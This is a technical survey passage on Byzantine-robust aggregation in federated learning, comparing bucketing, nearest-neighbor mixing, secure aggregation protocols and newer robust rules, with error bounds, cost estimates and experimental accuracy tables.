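Defenses need to be tested against attacks that violate their assumptions. For example, FoundationFL, another preprocessing method, adds artificial updates before aggregation and treats extreme values as a sign of an attacker. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) points out that this assumption is unreliable when clients hold different data, particularly against the "a little is enough" attack, whose vectors stay within the spread of honest updates.

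### Few clients and small models

Allouah and colleagues always used 17 clients and at least two attackers, so attackers made up 12% or more of the clients. Their comparison therefore doesn't cover settings with a few attackers among many clients, where mixing has its greatest theoretical advantage. Bucketing has been tested with 200 clients, but attackers made up at least 10% of them, and in theory, large buckets are advisable only when attackers are much rarer than that.

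The models were small as well. Allouah and colleagues trained networks with fewer than a million parameters, and the other comparisons also used small image classifiers. Bolatov and colleagues trained a small language model, but all the methods they compared used mixing, so their results do not show whether mixing helps. None of these experiments tests whether either step helps with models of the size that companies now deploy.

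## What do these steps cost in computation, privacy and prior knowledge?

The experiments so far used small models and at most 200 clients, and preprocessing takes little time at that scale. With larger models and more clients, the difference in running time between bucketing and mixing becomes large.

### Running costs

Bucketing adds each update to one bucket total, so it takes on the order of $dn$ operations, where $d$ is the number of model parameters. The robust rule then has only $n/s$ vectors to process. Mixing compares every pair of updates, which takes on the order of $dn^2$ operations. Allouah and colleagues point out that Krum takes about as many. The coordinate-wise median takes on the order of $dn$ operations, and the trimmed mean takes on the order of $dn\log n$.

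Suppose 1,000 clients, 100 of them attackers, train a model with a billion parameters, and the server uses buckets of four:

| Task | Operations per round |
|---|---|
| Bucketing | $10^{12}$ |
| Krum on all updates | $10^{15}$ |
| Krum on the 250 bucket averages | $6\times10^{13}$ |
| Mixing: distances | $10^{15}$ |
| Mixing: averages | $10^{14}$ |

The server computes distances for 499,500 pairs of updates, which takes about two operations per parameter for each pair. For the averages, it can add up all the updates once and then, for each neighborhood, subtract the 100 that the neighborhood leaves out.

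A chip that performs $10^{14}$ operations per second would finish the arithmetic in this example in about 11 seconds. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* says that the extra computation prevents the use of mixing in large-scale training, which is too strong for this case. Memory may be a bigger problem, because the 1,000 updates take up 4 terabytes at four bytes per number, while 250 running bucket totals take up 1 terabyte. But with 100,000 clients in a round, the same chip would need more than a day to compute the distances alone.

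Allouah and colleagues suggest approximate neighbor search as a way to save time. In the example it could eliminate most of the $10^{15}$ operations for the distances, but the $10^{14}$ for the averages would remain, so the total would fall about tenfold at best. Krum could save more because it returns only one mixture. The server can calculate the distance between two mixtures from the distances between the original updates:

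$$\|y_i-y_j\|^2=-\frac12\sum_{k,l}c_kc_l\,\|x_k-x_l\|^2 .$$

Here $c_k$ is $\frac{1}{n-f}$ if update $k$ is only in the neighborhood of $i$, $-\frac{1}{n-f}$ if it is only in the neighborhood of $j$, and 0 otherwise. The server can therefore run Krum first and compute only the average that Krum selects.

The theorem for mixing assumes exact neighbors, but its proof can tolerate small errors. It needs every attacker in a neighborhood to be at least as close to the pivot as every honest update left out. If the search instead ensures that each included update is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times as far away as each excluded one, the factor $8f/(n-f)$ becomes

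$$\frac{4\left(1+(1+\varepsilon)^2\right)f}{n-f}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.1$ this is about 10% larger. Many fast searches are randomized and meet such a condition only with high probability. A failed search may admit a very distant attacker, so the guarantee no longer holds in every round.

### Hiding updates from the server

Clients don't share their data, but a server can infer some of it from their updates. Secure aggregation prevents this by letting the server learn only the sum of the updates. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

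Suppose three clients hold 5, 7 and 9, and all results are taken modulo 100. The first and second clients agree on the number 40, the first and third on 75, and the second and third on 20. The first client computes $5+40+75=120$ and sends 20. The second computes $7-40+20=-13$ and sends 87, and the third computes $9-75-20=-86$ and sends 14. The numbers they send look random, but they add up to 121, which becomes 21, the true sum.

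Most robust rules need the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server. Bucketing avoids this conflict because the server needs only the sum of each bucket, as Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*. The clients in each bucket can run secure aggregation among themselves, and the server then applies its robust rule to the results. Zhu and colleagues prove that a server that follows the protocol learns nothing beyond the bucket sums. Clients must first clip their updates and round them to whole numbers, which changes only the constants in the error bounds.

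Clients have to know their bucket partners before they can mask their updates, so the server must announce the buckets first, which lets attackers tailor their vectors to each shuffle. The error bound for the geometric median still holds if the server draws the buckets after fixing the round's model, because the proof allows for the worst attack in every shuffle.

### Group size trades privacy for robustness

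A larger group hides each update among more others, but it also lets one attacker spoil more honest updates. Since the worst-case limit is $s<n/(2f)$, the share of attackers determines how much privacy is possible:

| Attackers | Largest safe group | Others hiding each update |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49 | 48 |
| 5% | 9 | 8 |
| 10% | 4 | 3 |
| 20% | 2 | 1 |
| 25% or more | 1 | 0 |

Grouping clients in pairs gives weak privacy protection, because a client that shares its own update with the server lets the server compute its partner's. Zhu and colleagues assume that such collusion does not happen.

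*Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering* (Velicheti, Xia and Koyejo, 2021) describes the same trade-off for SHARE, which runs secure aggregation in random groups and then applies any robust rule. Small groups also reduce the work of masking. With 100 clients in groups of four, each client agrees on random numbers with three partners instead of 99.

In one experiment on color images, 12 of 60 clients trained on wrong labels, and the server used a trimmed mean that dropped two thirds of its inputs. Groups of three did as well as training without an attack, while larger groups lowered accuracy. Velicheti and colleagues calculate that groups of three tolerate 13 attackers. However, a trimmed mean withstands only as many corrupted inputs as it drops from one end. Here that is a third of the 20 groups, so it is safe against at most six attackers. Training probably went well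 with 12 because the attack was mild and the clients had similar data.

SHARE can also regroup the same updates several times in a round and average the results. This reduces the variance but weakens privacy. Suppose four clients hold $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. Three different pairings reveal $a+b$, $a+c$ and $b+c$, among other sums, and the server can then compute

$$a=\frac{(a+b)+(a+c)-(b+c)}{2}.$$

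With 100 clients in groups of four, five groupings can be enough to recover every client's update. Ordinary bucketing may leak information in a similar way over many rounds, because it reshuffles the clients each round and momentum vectors change slowly.

Adding random noise to the updates is another way to protect privacy, but it increases the variance among honest updates that a robust rule must tolerate. In a simulation with 20 clients, five of them attackers, *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) found that the benefit of a trimmed mean shrank as the noise grew. The paper did not test bucketing, which would average out some of this noise.

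### Neighbor mixing without seeing the updates

Mixing is harder to combine with secure aggregation because the server needs the distance between every pair of updates, and the masks hide those distances. The server also cannot safely see the mixtures, because if two neighborhoods differ in one member, it can subtract one total from the other to get the difference between two clients' updates.

Egger and Bitar (2025), in *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, solve this with secret sharing, which splits a vector into pieces that reveal nothing until enough of them come together. Their protocol works as follows:

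1. Each client hides its update $x_i$ in a polynomial $p_i(t)=x_i+t\,r_1+\dots+t^z r_z$ with random vectors $r_1,\dots,r_z$. It sends every other client the polynomial's value at a different point.
2. For every pair of updates, each client computes the squared distance between the two values it holds and sends the result to the server.
3. The server combines these results into the true distances and chooses the neighborhoods.
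4. The server retrieves the sum of each neighborhood by a method that hides its members from the clients. The clients first add a shared random vector, so the server sees only a masked sum.
5. The server splits each masked sum into new pieces and returns them to the clients, which remove the mask.
6. The clients and the server compute distances between the mixtures in the same way. Krum selects one mixture, and the server recovers only that one.

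Steps 2 and 3 work because squaring the difference of two such polynomials gives another polynomial, whose value at zero is the squared distance. Suppose two clients hold 3 and 8 and use $3+2t$ and $8+5t$. The squared difference is $(5+3t)^2$, which equals 64, 121 and 196 at $t=1,2,3$. The server can compute the value at zero from these three values: $3\cdot64-3\cdot121+196=25$, which is $(8-3)^2$. The actual protocol also adds fresh randomness, so that the server learns nothing else from these values.

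A group of up to $z$ clients learns nothing about another client's update or neighbors beyond what follows from the group's own updates, the final result and the list of clients whose mixtures the server selected. The server learns the final result, the distances between the updates and the distances between the mixtures. It could calculate the mixture distances from the update distances using the formula given earlier, so the mixture distances reveal nothing more. The update distances still reveal a good deal, such as which clients hold similar data. For Krum, the server could also use the formula to choose the winner from the update distances and then retrieve one mixture instead of $n$.

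The robustness guarantee is the same as for ordinary mixing, but the protocol requires

$$n>\max\{3f,\;2(z+f)\}.$$

Attackers must therefore make up less than a third of the clients, instead of less than half. With 100 clients and ten attackers, the protocol tolerates up to 39 clients pooling what they know. The clients also need shared randomness that the server cannot see, and none of them may collude with the server. The protocol handles only distance-based rules, which excludes trimmed means and coordinate-wise medians.

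The main obstacle is communication. Each client exchanges on the order of $dn^2$ numbers per round, compared with $d$, the size of the model, in ordinary federated learning. With 1,000 clients, that is about a million times as many. BREA, an earlier private protocol, needs only about $dn+n^2$, but it has no mixing step and uses Multi-Krum, which averages the several updates that Krum ranks highest. *PriRoAgg* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2024) criticizes such protocols for revealing distances and proposes a framework that reveals only aggregated information, but does not apply it to mixing.

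Egger and Bitar reduce the overhead by compressing the updates. Each client measures how its loss changes when the model moves slightly in a few shared random directions, and it sends only those measurements. They tested this on handwritten digits, with very uneven data across 40 clients, ten of which were attackers. The table gives the best accuracy (%) during training, averaged over five runs.

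| Rule | Little | Inner | Sign flip | Label flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 74.0 | 23.5 | 45.5 | 62.1 |
| Krum, mixing | 86.9 | 52.2 | 61.5 | 89.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 86.1 | 45.5 | 52.8 | 87.1 |
| Multi-Krum, mixing | 86.9 | 60.0 | 61.1 | 89.3 |
| Multi-Krum, mixing, compressed | 89.2 | 54.9 | 60.8 | 90.0 |

Mixing helped in every comparison, although it raised Multi-Krum's accuracy by less than a point against the "a little is enough" attack. Compression replaced 7,840 numbers with 64 and reduced accuracy only slightly, except against inner-product manipulation, where the loss was larger.

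Egger and Bitar also fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, using 15 clients and only five numbers per update. Training worked under attack, but it took 20,000 rounds, and mixing improved Multi-Krum less than it had on the digits.

### What happens if the server misjudges the number of attackers?

Nearest-neighbor mixing and bucketing both need an estimate $\hat f$ of the number of attackers $f$, which is unknown in practice. Mixing uses the estimate to set the neighborhood size, $n-\hat f$, and bucketing uses it to set the largest safe bucket size $s$. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* analyzes the consequences of a wrong estimate.

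If the estimate $\hat f$ is too low, the error may be unbounded. For example, a trimmed mean that drops 10 values from each end fails against 11 attackers who all send huge values, because one of those values remains in the average. The paper proves that, for some robust rules, training can then diverge at any constant learning rate. It does not prove this for all robust rules, and some, such as the median, do not use $\hat f$ at all.

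Adding a mixing step removes this advantage of the median. With 100 clients and $\hat f=10$, each neighborhood has 90 members. If there are 11 attackers, only 89 clients are honest, so every neighborhood must include an attacker, however distant. The attackers can then move all 100 averages as far as they like. Bucketing leaves more room for error:

| Method, set up for 10 attackers among 100 clients | Most attackers it withstands |
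|---|---|
| Median alone | 49 |
| Buckets of two, then median | 24 |
| Buckets of four, then median | 12 |
| Trimmed mean | 10 |
| Mixing, then median | 10 |

An estimate that is too high costs accuracy. Any rule that guarantees a finite $\kappa$ against $\hat f$ attackers has a coefficient of at least

$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}$$

when there are really $f\le\hat f$. The reason is that the rule must ignore any $\hat f$ clients who disagree with all the others, even if they are honest. With 100 clients and ten attackers, the lower bound is 0.125 for a correct estimate and 0.5 for $\hat f=30$.

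The analysis covers mixing but not bucketing. It proves that mixing followed by Krum has a coefficient of at most $84\hat f/(n-f-\hat f)$, which is 84 times the lower bound.

The paper's experiments use only a trimmed mean without preprocessing. The task is image classification on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, and the attackers send random noise. The table gives percent accuracy when the clients' data is very uneven (Dirichlet parameter 0.1) and when it is similar (parameter 10).

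| $\hat f$ | No attackers, uneven | No attackers, similar | Four attackers, uneven | Four attackers, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

When clients held different data, underestimating the number of attackers by one ruined training, while overestimating it by three lowered accuracy by about 11 points. When clients held similar data, overestimating lowered accuracy by less than three points, with or without attackers. Overestimating therefore does the most harm when clients hold different data, which is also when preprocessing is most useful.

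### Choosing a step and a bucket size

For a median with 1% attackers, the theory allows buckets of up to 49 clients, but Karimireddy and colleagues recommend buckets of two ($s=2$). In their test with 53 clients, larger buckets made training converge faster, but buckets of two worked well enough. This size is safe whenever attackers make up less than a quarter of the clients, so the server needs only a rough estimate of how many attackers there are.

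Larger buckets make sense if the server has good reason to believe that attackers are rare, or if it needs them for privacy. It should calculate the maximum bucket size from the largest plausible number of attackers rather than the expected number. If attackers may make up a quarter of the clients or more, the server should not use bucketing.

Mixing is the better choice against strong attacks if the server is allowed to see individual updates and can put a reliable upper limit on the number of attackers. The server should set $\hat f$ to that limit, because an overestimate loses some accuracy but an underestimate can destroy the model. With client sampling, the limit has to hold for the clients sampled in each round. If no reliable limit is available, buckets of two followed by a median leave a wider margin for error.

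## Do newer aggregation rules make preprocessing unnecessary?

Preprocessing repairs rules that cope badly with uneven data, so a rule that copes well should not need it. The trimmed mean is a puzzling exception. In the main experiment with 17 clients, mixing raised its worst accuracy over five attacks from 27.5% to 79%, even though its $\kappa$ is already of the best possible order and mixing worsens its proved bound.

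### Why mixing helps the trimmed mean

With 17 clients and four attackers, nearest-neighbor mixing raises the trimmed mean's proved coefficient from 3.9 to 11.9. The researchers who proposed mixing suspect that worst-case theory doesn't capture what happens on average.

The ten-client example, with four honest clients at +1, four at −1 and two attackers, supports this explanation. These are the squared errors:

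| Both attackers send | Trimmed mean alone | Mixing, then trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| a huge value | 0.11 | 0 |
| +1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2.9 | 0.11 | 0.42 |

Mixing makes the worst case about four times as bad, so the theory correctly shows no improvement. But only a carefully placed attack does this damage, and a crude one does none. The accuracy results show a similar pattern. Mixing raised the trimmed mean's accuracy by about 57 points under label flipping and sign flipping, which ignore the server's rule, but by only 3 and 10 points under the two tuned attacks.

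Another reason is that $\kappa$ measures the error relative to the honest variance, which can be much larger than the squared length of the average gradient when clients hold very different data. An error that is small by this measure can then cancel the gradient completely.

Suppose each of 13 honest clients has data unlike anyone else's, so that client $i$ sends a vector with 1 in entry $i$ and 0 everywhere else. The honest average is 1/13 in every entry. Four attackers send −10 in every entry. In each entry, the trimmed mean drops the four attackers' values from the bottom and the single 1 and three zeros from the top. Only zeros remain, so the model stops updating. Yet the squared error is 1/12 of the honest variance, far below the guaranteed limit of 3.9 times that variance.

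Mixing followed by the trimmed mean returns the exact average here. Trimming treats each entry separately, and in any one entry an honest client with rare data looks like an outlier. Mixing uses the distance between whole vectors, and by that measure the attackers are much farther away than any honest client. If the attackers instead send the honest average with its sign reversed, they get into the neighborhoods. The output still points in the right direction, but it has about half the correct length if the server breaks ties at random. The trimmed mean alone again returns zero.

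### A Huber-type rule with a small constant

*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, which described mixing as simulated gossip, also proposes a rule with a much smaller $\kappa$. The rule builds on the Huber loss, a classic tool of robust statistics that grows with the square of small distances but only in proportion to large ones:

$$\psi_\tau(z)=\begin{cases}\frac12\|z\|^2 & \text{if }\|z\|\le\tau,\\ \tau\|z\|-\frac12\tau^2 & \text{if }\|z\|>\tau.\end{cases}$$

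For a fixed threshold $\tau$, the estimate is the point $y$ that minimizes $\sum_i\psi_\tau(x_i-y)$. Centered clipping takes steps toward this point, but the user has to choose the radius. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* sets the threshold by rank instead. In each iteration, the server measures how far every update lies from its current estimate $y_t$, sets $\tau_t$ to the $2f$-th longest of these distances, and shortens any longer difference to that length. The new estimate is

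$$y_{t+1}=y_t+\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-y_t)\min\left(1,\frac{\tau_t}{\|x_i-y_t\|}\right).$$

This is the same clipping step that improved mixing, but here the server takes several steps from a single moving point rather than one step from each of the $n$ updates.

The proof is correspondingly short. Let $d_t$ be the squared distance from $y_t$ to the honest average and $V$ the honest variance. The earlier argument for clipping gives

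$$d_{t+1}\le\frac{2f}{n-f}\,(d_t+V).$$

If $f<n/3$, the factor in front is below 1, and repeating the step brings $d_t$ down to at most $\kappa V$ with

$$\kappa=\frac{2f}{n-3f}.$$

The server needs only $f$ and a starting point. With 100 clients and ten attackers, three iterations starting from the coordinate-wise median guarantee a coefficient of 0.34, close to the limit of 0.29. The table gives the proved coefficients for 100 clients, including those of the truncated-quadratic rule described below.

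| Method | $f=5$ | $f=10$ | $f=20$ | $f=30$ | $f=40$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0.056 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Huber-type rule | 0.12 | 0.29 | 1.0 | 6.0 | none |
| Trimmed mean | 0.35 | 0.84 | 2.7 | 7.9 | 36 |
| Truncated-quadratic rule | 0.35 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 14 | 79 |
| Mixing with clipping, then median | 1.1 | 2.7 | 8.1 | 23 | 99 |

When disagreement grows with the gradient at rate $B^2=1$, the Huber-type rule guarantees convergence with up to 20% attackers, compared with 11% for the trimmed mean and 4.4% for mixing with clipping and a median. The paper puts the trimmed mean's limit at about 4%, but both its own coefficient for the trimmed mean and the original one give a higher limit.

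In theory, this rule leaves nothing for mixing to repair. Putting nearest-neighbor mixing in front of it gives

$$\frac{8f}{n-f}\left(1+\frac{2f}{n-3f}\right)=\frac{8f}{n-3f},$$

exactly four times the coefficient of the rule alone. Mixing with clipping doubles it.

In practice, the small constant did not prevent failures on very uneven data. The paper's experiment used the Huber-type rule and ordinary gradient descent to train a linear classifier on handwritten digits, with 40 honest clients and a tuned version of the "a little is enough" attack. The table shows the remaining error as a share of the starting error.

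| Data | 1 attacker | 5 attackers | 10 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very uneven (Dirichlet parameter 0.1) | 47% | over 100% | over 100% |
| Uneven (parameter 1) | 4.6% | 87% | over 100% |
| Same distribution for all | 0.35% | 7.7% | 29% |

The paper compares the rule with the trimmed mean and Krum but not with bucketing or mixing, so its experiments do not show whether preprocessing would have prevented these failures. The example with 13 separate entries suggests that it sometimes could. In that example, the Huber-type rule, starting from the median, returns about −0.009 in every entry instead of 0.077, because the four distant attackers still shift the estimate. Mixing followed by the trimmed mean has no error.

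### A rule that drops distant updates

*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* objects to Huber-type rules for this reason. Under the Huber loss, an attacker's pull is limited but never disappears, however far away its vector is. The paper replaces that loss with one that stops growing at the threshold, $\frac12\min(\|z\|^2,\tau^2)$, so an update beyond the threshold has no pull at all. The server repeats

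$$v_{k+1}=v_k+\frac1n\sum_{i:\,\|x_i-v_k\|\le\tau_k}(x_i-v_k).$$

The paper states a finite coefficient for any corrupted fraction $\delta$ below one half:

$$\kappa=\frac{4\delta}{1-2\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)}}.$$

This coefficient is of the best order when attackers are rare, but in the table above it exceeds the trimmed mean's once attackers make up 10% of the clients. The printed formula is also slightly too small. Suppose there are 60 honest clients, 51 at 0 and nine at 1, and 40 attackers at −7.7. If the iteration starts at $-308/91$, or about −3.38, it stays there, and the squared error is 98 times the honest variance, more than the 79 times given by the formula.

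A more practical difficulty is the threshold. The theorem requires

$$\tau_k^2=\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\left(\|v_k-\bar x\|^2+V\right),$$

where $\bar x$ is the honest average and $V$ the honest variance, neither of which the server knows. The paper estimates $\bar x$ by the coordinate-wise median and $V$ from the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their median. In tests on handwritten digits, these estimates worked about as well as the true values. They can fail when each client's data is unique. In the example with 13 separate entries, both are zero, so a server that starts from the median sets the threshold to zero and discards every update.

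Attackers can place their vectors just inside even the correct threshold, as they can with mixing. In the ten-client example, attackers at 2.88 cause a squared error of 0.33 if the iteration starts from the plain average. At 2.9 they are outside the threshold and cause no error.

The reported accuracies are nevertheless high. With 20 clients, six of them attackers, and half of the images sorted by digit before distribution, the new rule's lowest accuracy over six attacks was 93.4%, compared with 86.8% for the next best rule, the coordinate-wise median. With 70% of the images sorted, the new rule still reached 92.1%, while every competitor fell to about 10% under at least one attack.

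Those competitors had no preprocessing. The paper compares its rule with mixing and bucketing only under the attack described earlier, in which attackers send an enlarged, reversed honest average. Mixing kept other rules accurate with as many as nine attackers among the 20 clients, though with six attackers it failed once more than 80% of the images were sorted. The truncated-quadratic rule did best throughout. But this attack uses very long vectors, which the rule removes completely, and the paper did not test attackers who send vectors just inside the threshold.

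The rule has an advantage over mixing when the number of attackers is uncertain. In the tests, accuracy changed little when the server assumed that almost half of the clients were attackers.

### Adaptive clipping

A server can also shorten long updates before any other step, as in the original experiments on mixing, which used a fixed maximum length. In *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) found that when the server used mixing followed by the trimmed mean, a fixed limit helped against sign flipping but failed completely against label flipping. They also prove that a fixed limit breaks the guarantee based on $\kappa$. For example, if all honest clients send the same vector, a rule with a finite $\kappa$ must return it exactly, but a fixed limit shortens that vector if it exceeds the limit.

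Their alternative, adaptive robust clipping (ARC), sets the limit from the updates themselves. The server sorts the updates by length and shortens the longest $k=\lfloor 2f(n-f)/n\rfloor$ to the length of the next longest. With 17 clients and four attackers, this shortens the six longest. Since $k$ is at least $f$, no update is then longer than the longest honest one.

ARC changes the coefficient of the method that follows it from $\kappa$ to at most

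$$\kappa+\frac{2f}{n-2f}.$$

Like mixing before a trimmed mean, ARC worsens the proved bound but helps in practice. Allouah and colleagues found that adding ARC to mixing and a robust rule consistently improved accuracy, most of all with very uneven data and many attackers. Their partial explanation is that ARC limits the length of the server's step, so training can do better than the general lower bound if the honest gradients are not too large at the starting model. The benefit depends on a good starting model, and it shrank when they scaled up the initial parameters.

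ARC takes far less computation than mixing, since it measures each update's length once and does not compare pairs.

### Duplicated updates and weighted losses

*Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, 2025) proposes FoundationFL, which makes the inputs more alike by adding copies of one of them. The server forms two extreme vectors from the largest and smallest values of each entry across the updates. It then finds the update whose distance to the nearer extreme is largest, adds many copies of it, and applies a trimmed mean or median to the originals and copies together. Fang and colleagues report that FoundationFL clearly outperformed existing defenses on six datasets under 12 attacks.

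However, attackers can choose which update the server copies. One attacker sends an enormous value $A$ in every entry and the others send $A/2$, which lies midway between the extremes and so gets the highest score. With 100 clients and 50 copies, 25 attackers and the copies of their update make up half of the 150 inputs and can move the median as far as the attackers like. Without the copies, the median withstands 49 attackers.

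*A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* reduces disagreement among honest clients by changing how they train. All clients agree on a target share $q^y$ for each label $y$. A client whose share of that label is $p_i^y$ multiplies the loss on each example with that label by $q^y/p_i^y$. If a client's images are one sixth dogs, one sixth flowers and two thirds frogs, and the target is one third each, dogs and flowers get weight 2 and frogs get weight 1/2. The client's gradient then resembles that of a client with balanced data.

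Weighting cannot supply a label that a client lacks, so a client with images of only one digit still sends a gradient for that digit alone. The method also requires clients to know the target, and attackers can distort the target if the server calculates it from the label shares that clients report.

The same paper uses images of clothing to compare its method with FoundationFL, bucketing and nearest-neighbor mixing. The table gives accuracy (%) on very uneven data (Dirichlet parameter 0.3), averaged over the course of training, four robust rules and five attacks.

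| Method | 2 attackers | 4 attackers | 6 attackers | 8 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust rule alone | 72.6 | 60.3 | 41.2 | 16.7 |
| Bucketing | 75.7 | 67.4 | 41.2 | 16.7 |
| FoundationFL | 47.8 | 41.7 | 38.1 | 31.2 |
| Mixing | 79.4 | 74.0 | 54.2 | 30.5 |
| Weighted loss | 78.0 | 76.3 | 70.8 | 42.3 |
| Weighted loss, mixing | 78.5 | 77.4 | 73.9 | 48.8 |

A separate research group also found that mixing did better than bucketing at every number of attackers. FoundationFL lowered accuracy except with eight attackers, contrary to its original results. A likely reason is that many copies of one client's update give that client's data too much weight.

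With four or more attackers, combining weighted losses and mixing worked best. The combination still reached 69.3% with six attackers when they also misreported their label shares. On a task with 100 classes, where many clients probably lacked some labels, the combination reached only 64.0% with two attackers, while mixing alone reached 69.6%.

### Learned weights and normalized gradients

Parsa and colleagues, whose tests of bucketing came up earlier, were proposing a rule that learns how much weight each client should have. The server chooses the weights $w_i$ and the model $\theta$ together to minimize

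$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i L_i(\theta).$$

The clients' weights add up to 1, none may exceed a set limit, and only a set number of clients may have a positive weight. In each round, the server sends out a provisional model, and the clients return their losses and gradients for that model. The server then gives more weight to clients whose gradients agree with the overall direction and whose losses are low. This requires two exchanges per training step, though Parsa and colleagues found that faster progress made up for much of the extra communication.

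On color images with very uneven data and 40% of clients sending reversed gradients, the method reached 59.4% accuracy, compared with 56.2% for the best competitor, Bulyan without bucketing. Its main guarantee assumes that no attacker's vector is longer than the longest honest one, which the server tries to ensure by clipping. Because the method favors low losses, it may also reduce the influence of honest clients with unusual data. Parsa and colleagues did not combine it with mixing, which would require deciding which client's loss to assign to a mixed update.

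Zuo, Yan and colleagues (2025) propose the alternative that needs the least computation in *Efficient Federated Learning Against Byzantine Attacks and Data Heterogeneity*. The server scales every gradient to length 1 and takes a weighted average, so an attacker gains nothing by sending a long vector. The computation grows in proportion to $dn$. They prove that training approaches a point where the gradient is small, and that the remaining error vanishes under further conditions, which must exclude the cases used to prove the general lower bound.

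Scaling also discards information about honest clients. If three honest clients send 3, −1 and −1, their average is 1/3, but after scaling it is −1/3, so the model moves the wrong way even without an attack. Mixing the gradients before scaling them would avoid this error when there are no attackers, but would lose the saving in computation.

### Replacing the rule or keeping the step

The Huber-type rule is the strongest argument for abandoning preprocessing. It has the smallest proved coefficient of the methods in the table when attackers make up at most 30% of clients, and it doesn't compare pairs of updates. With 1,000 clients and a billion parameters, ten iterations of the rule take less than a tenth of the operations that nearest-neighbor mixing needs to compute its distances.

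Repeating the mixing can narrow the gap in the guarantees, because the theorem applies again each time. With clipping, many repetitions bring the coefficient for any standard rule down to $4f/(n-5f)$. For 100 clients and five attackers, this is 0.27, which is less than the trimmed mean's 0.35 but still more than twice the Huber-type rule's 0.12. The server must also compute another full set of distances for each repetition.

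The experimental evidence favors keeping mixing for now, and a server can add it without changing what clients do. No published experiment appears to compare mixing with the Huber-type rule. That comparison would be easy to run because the rule's code builds on the ByzFL library, which already includes mixing.

None of these rules replaces bucketing when secure aggregation hides individual updates. The Huber-type rule could then guarantee a bounded error only if fewer than a third of the groups contained an attacker. With groups of two clients, attackers would have to make up less than a sixth of all clients, compared with less than a quarter for a median.
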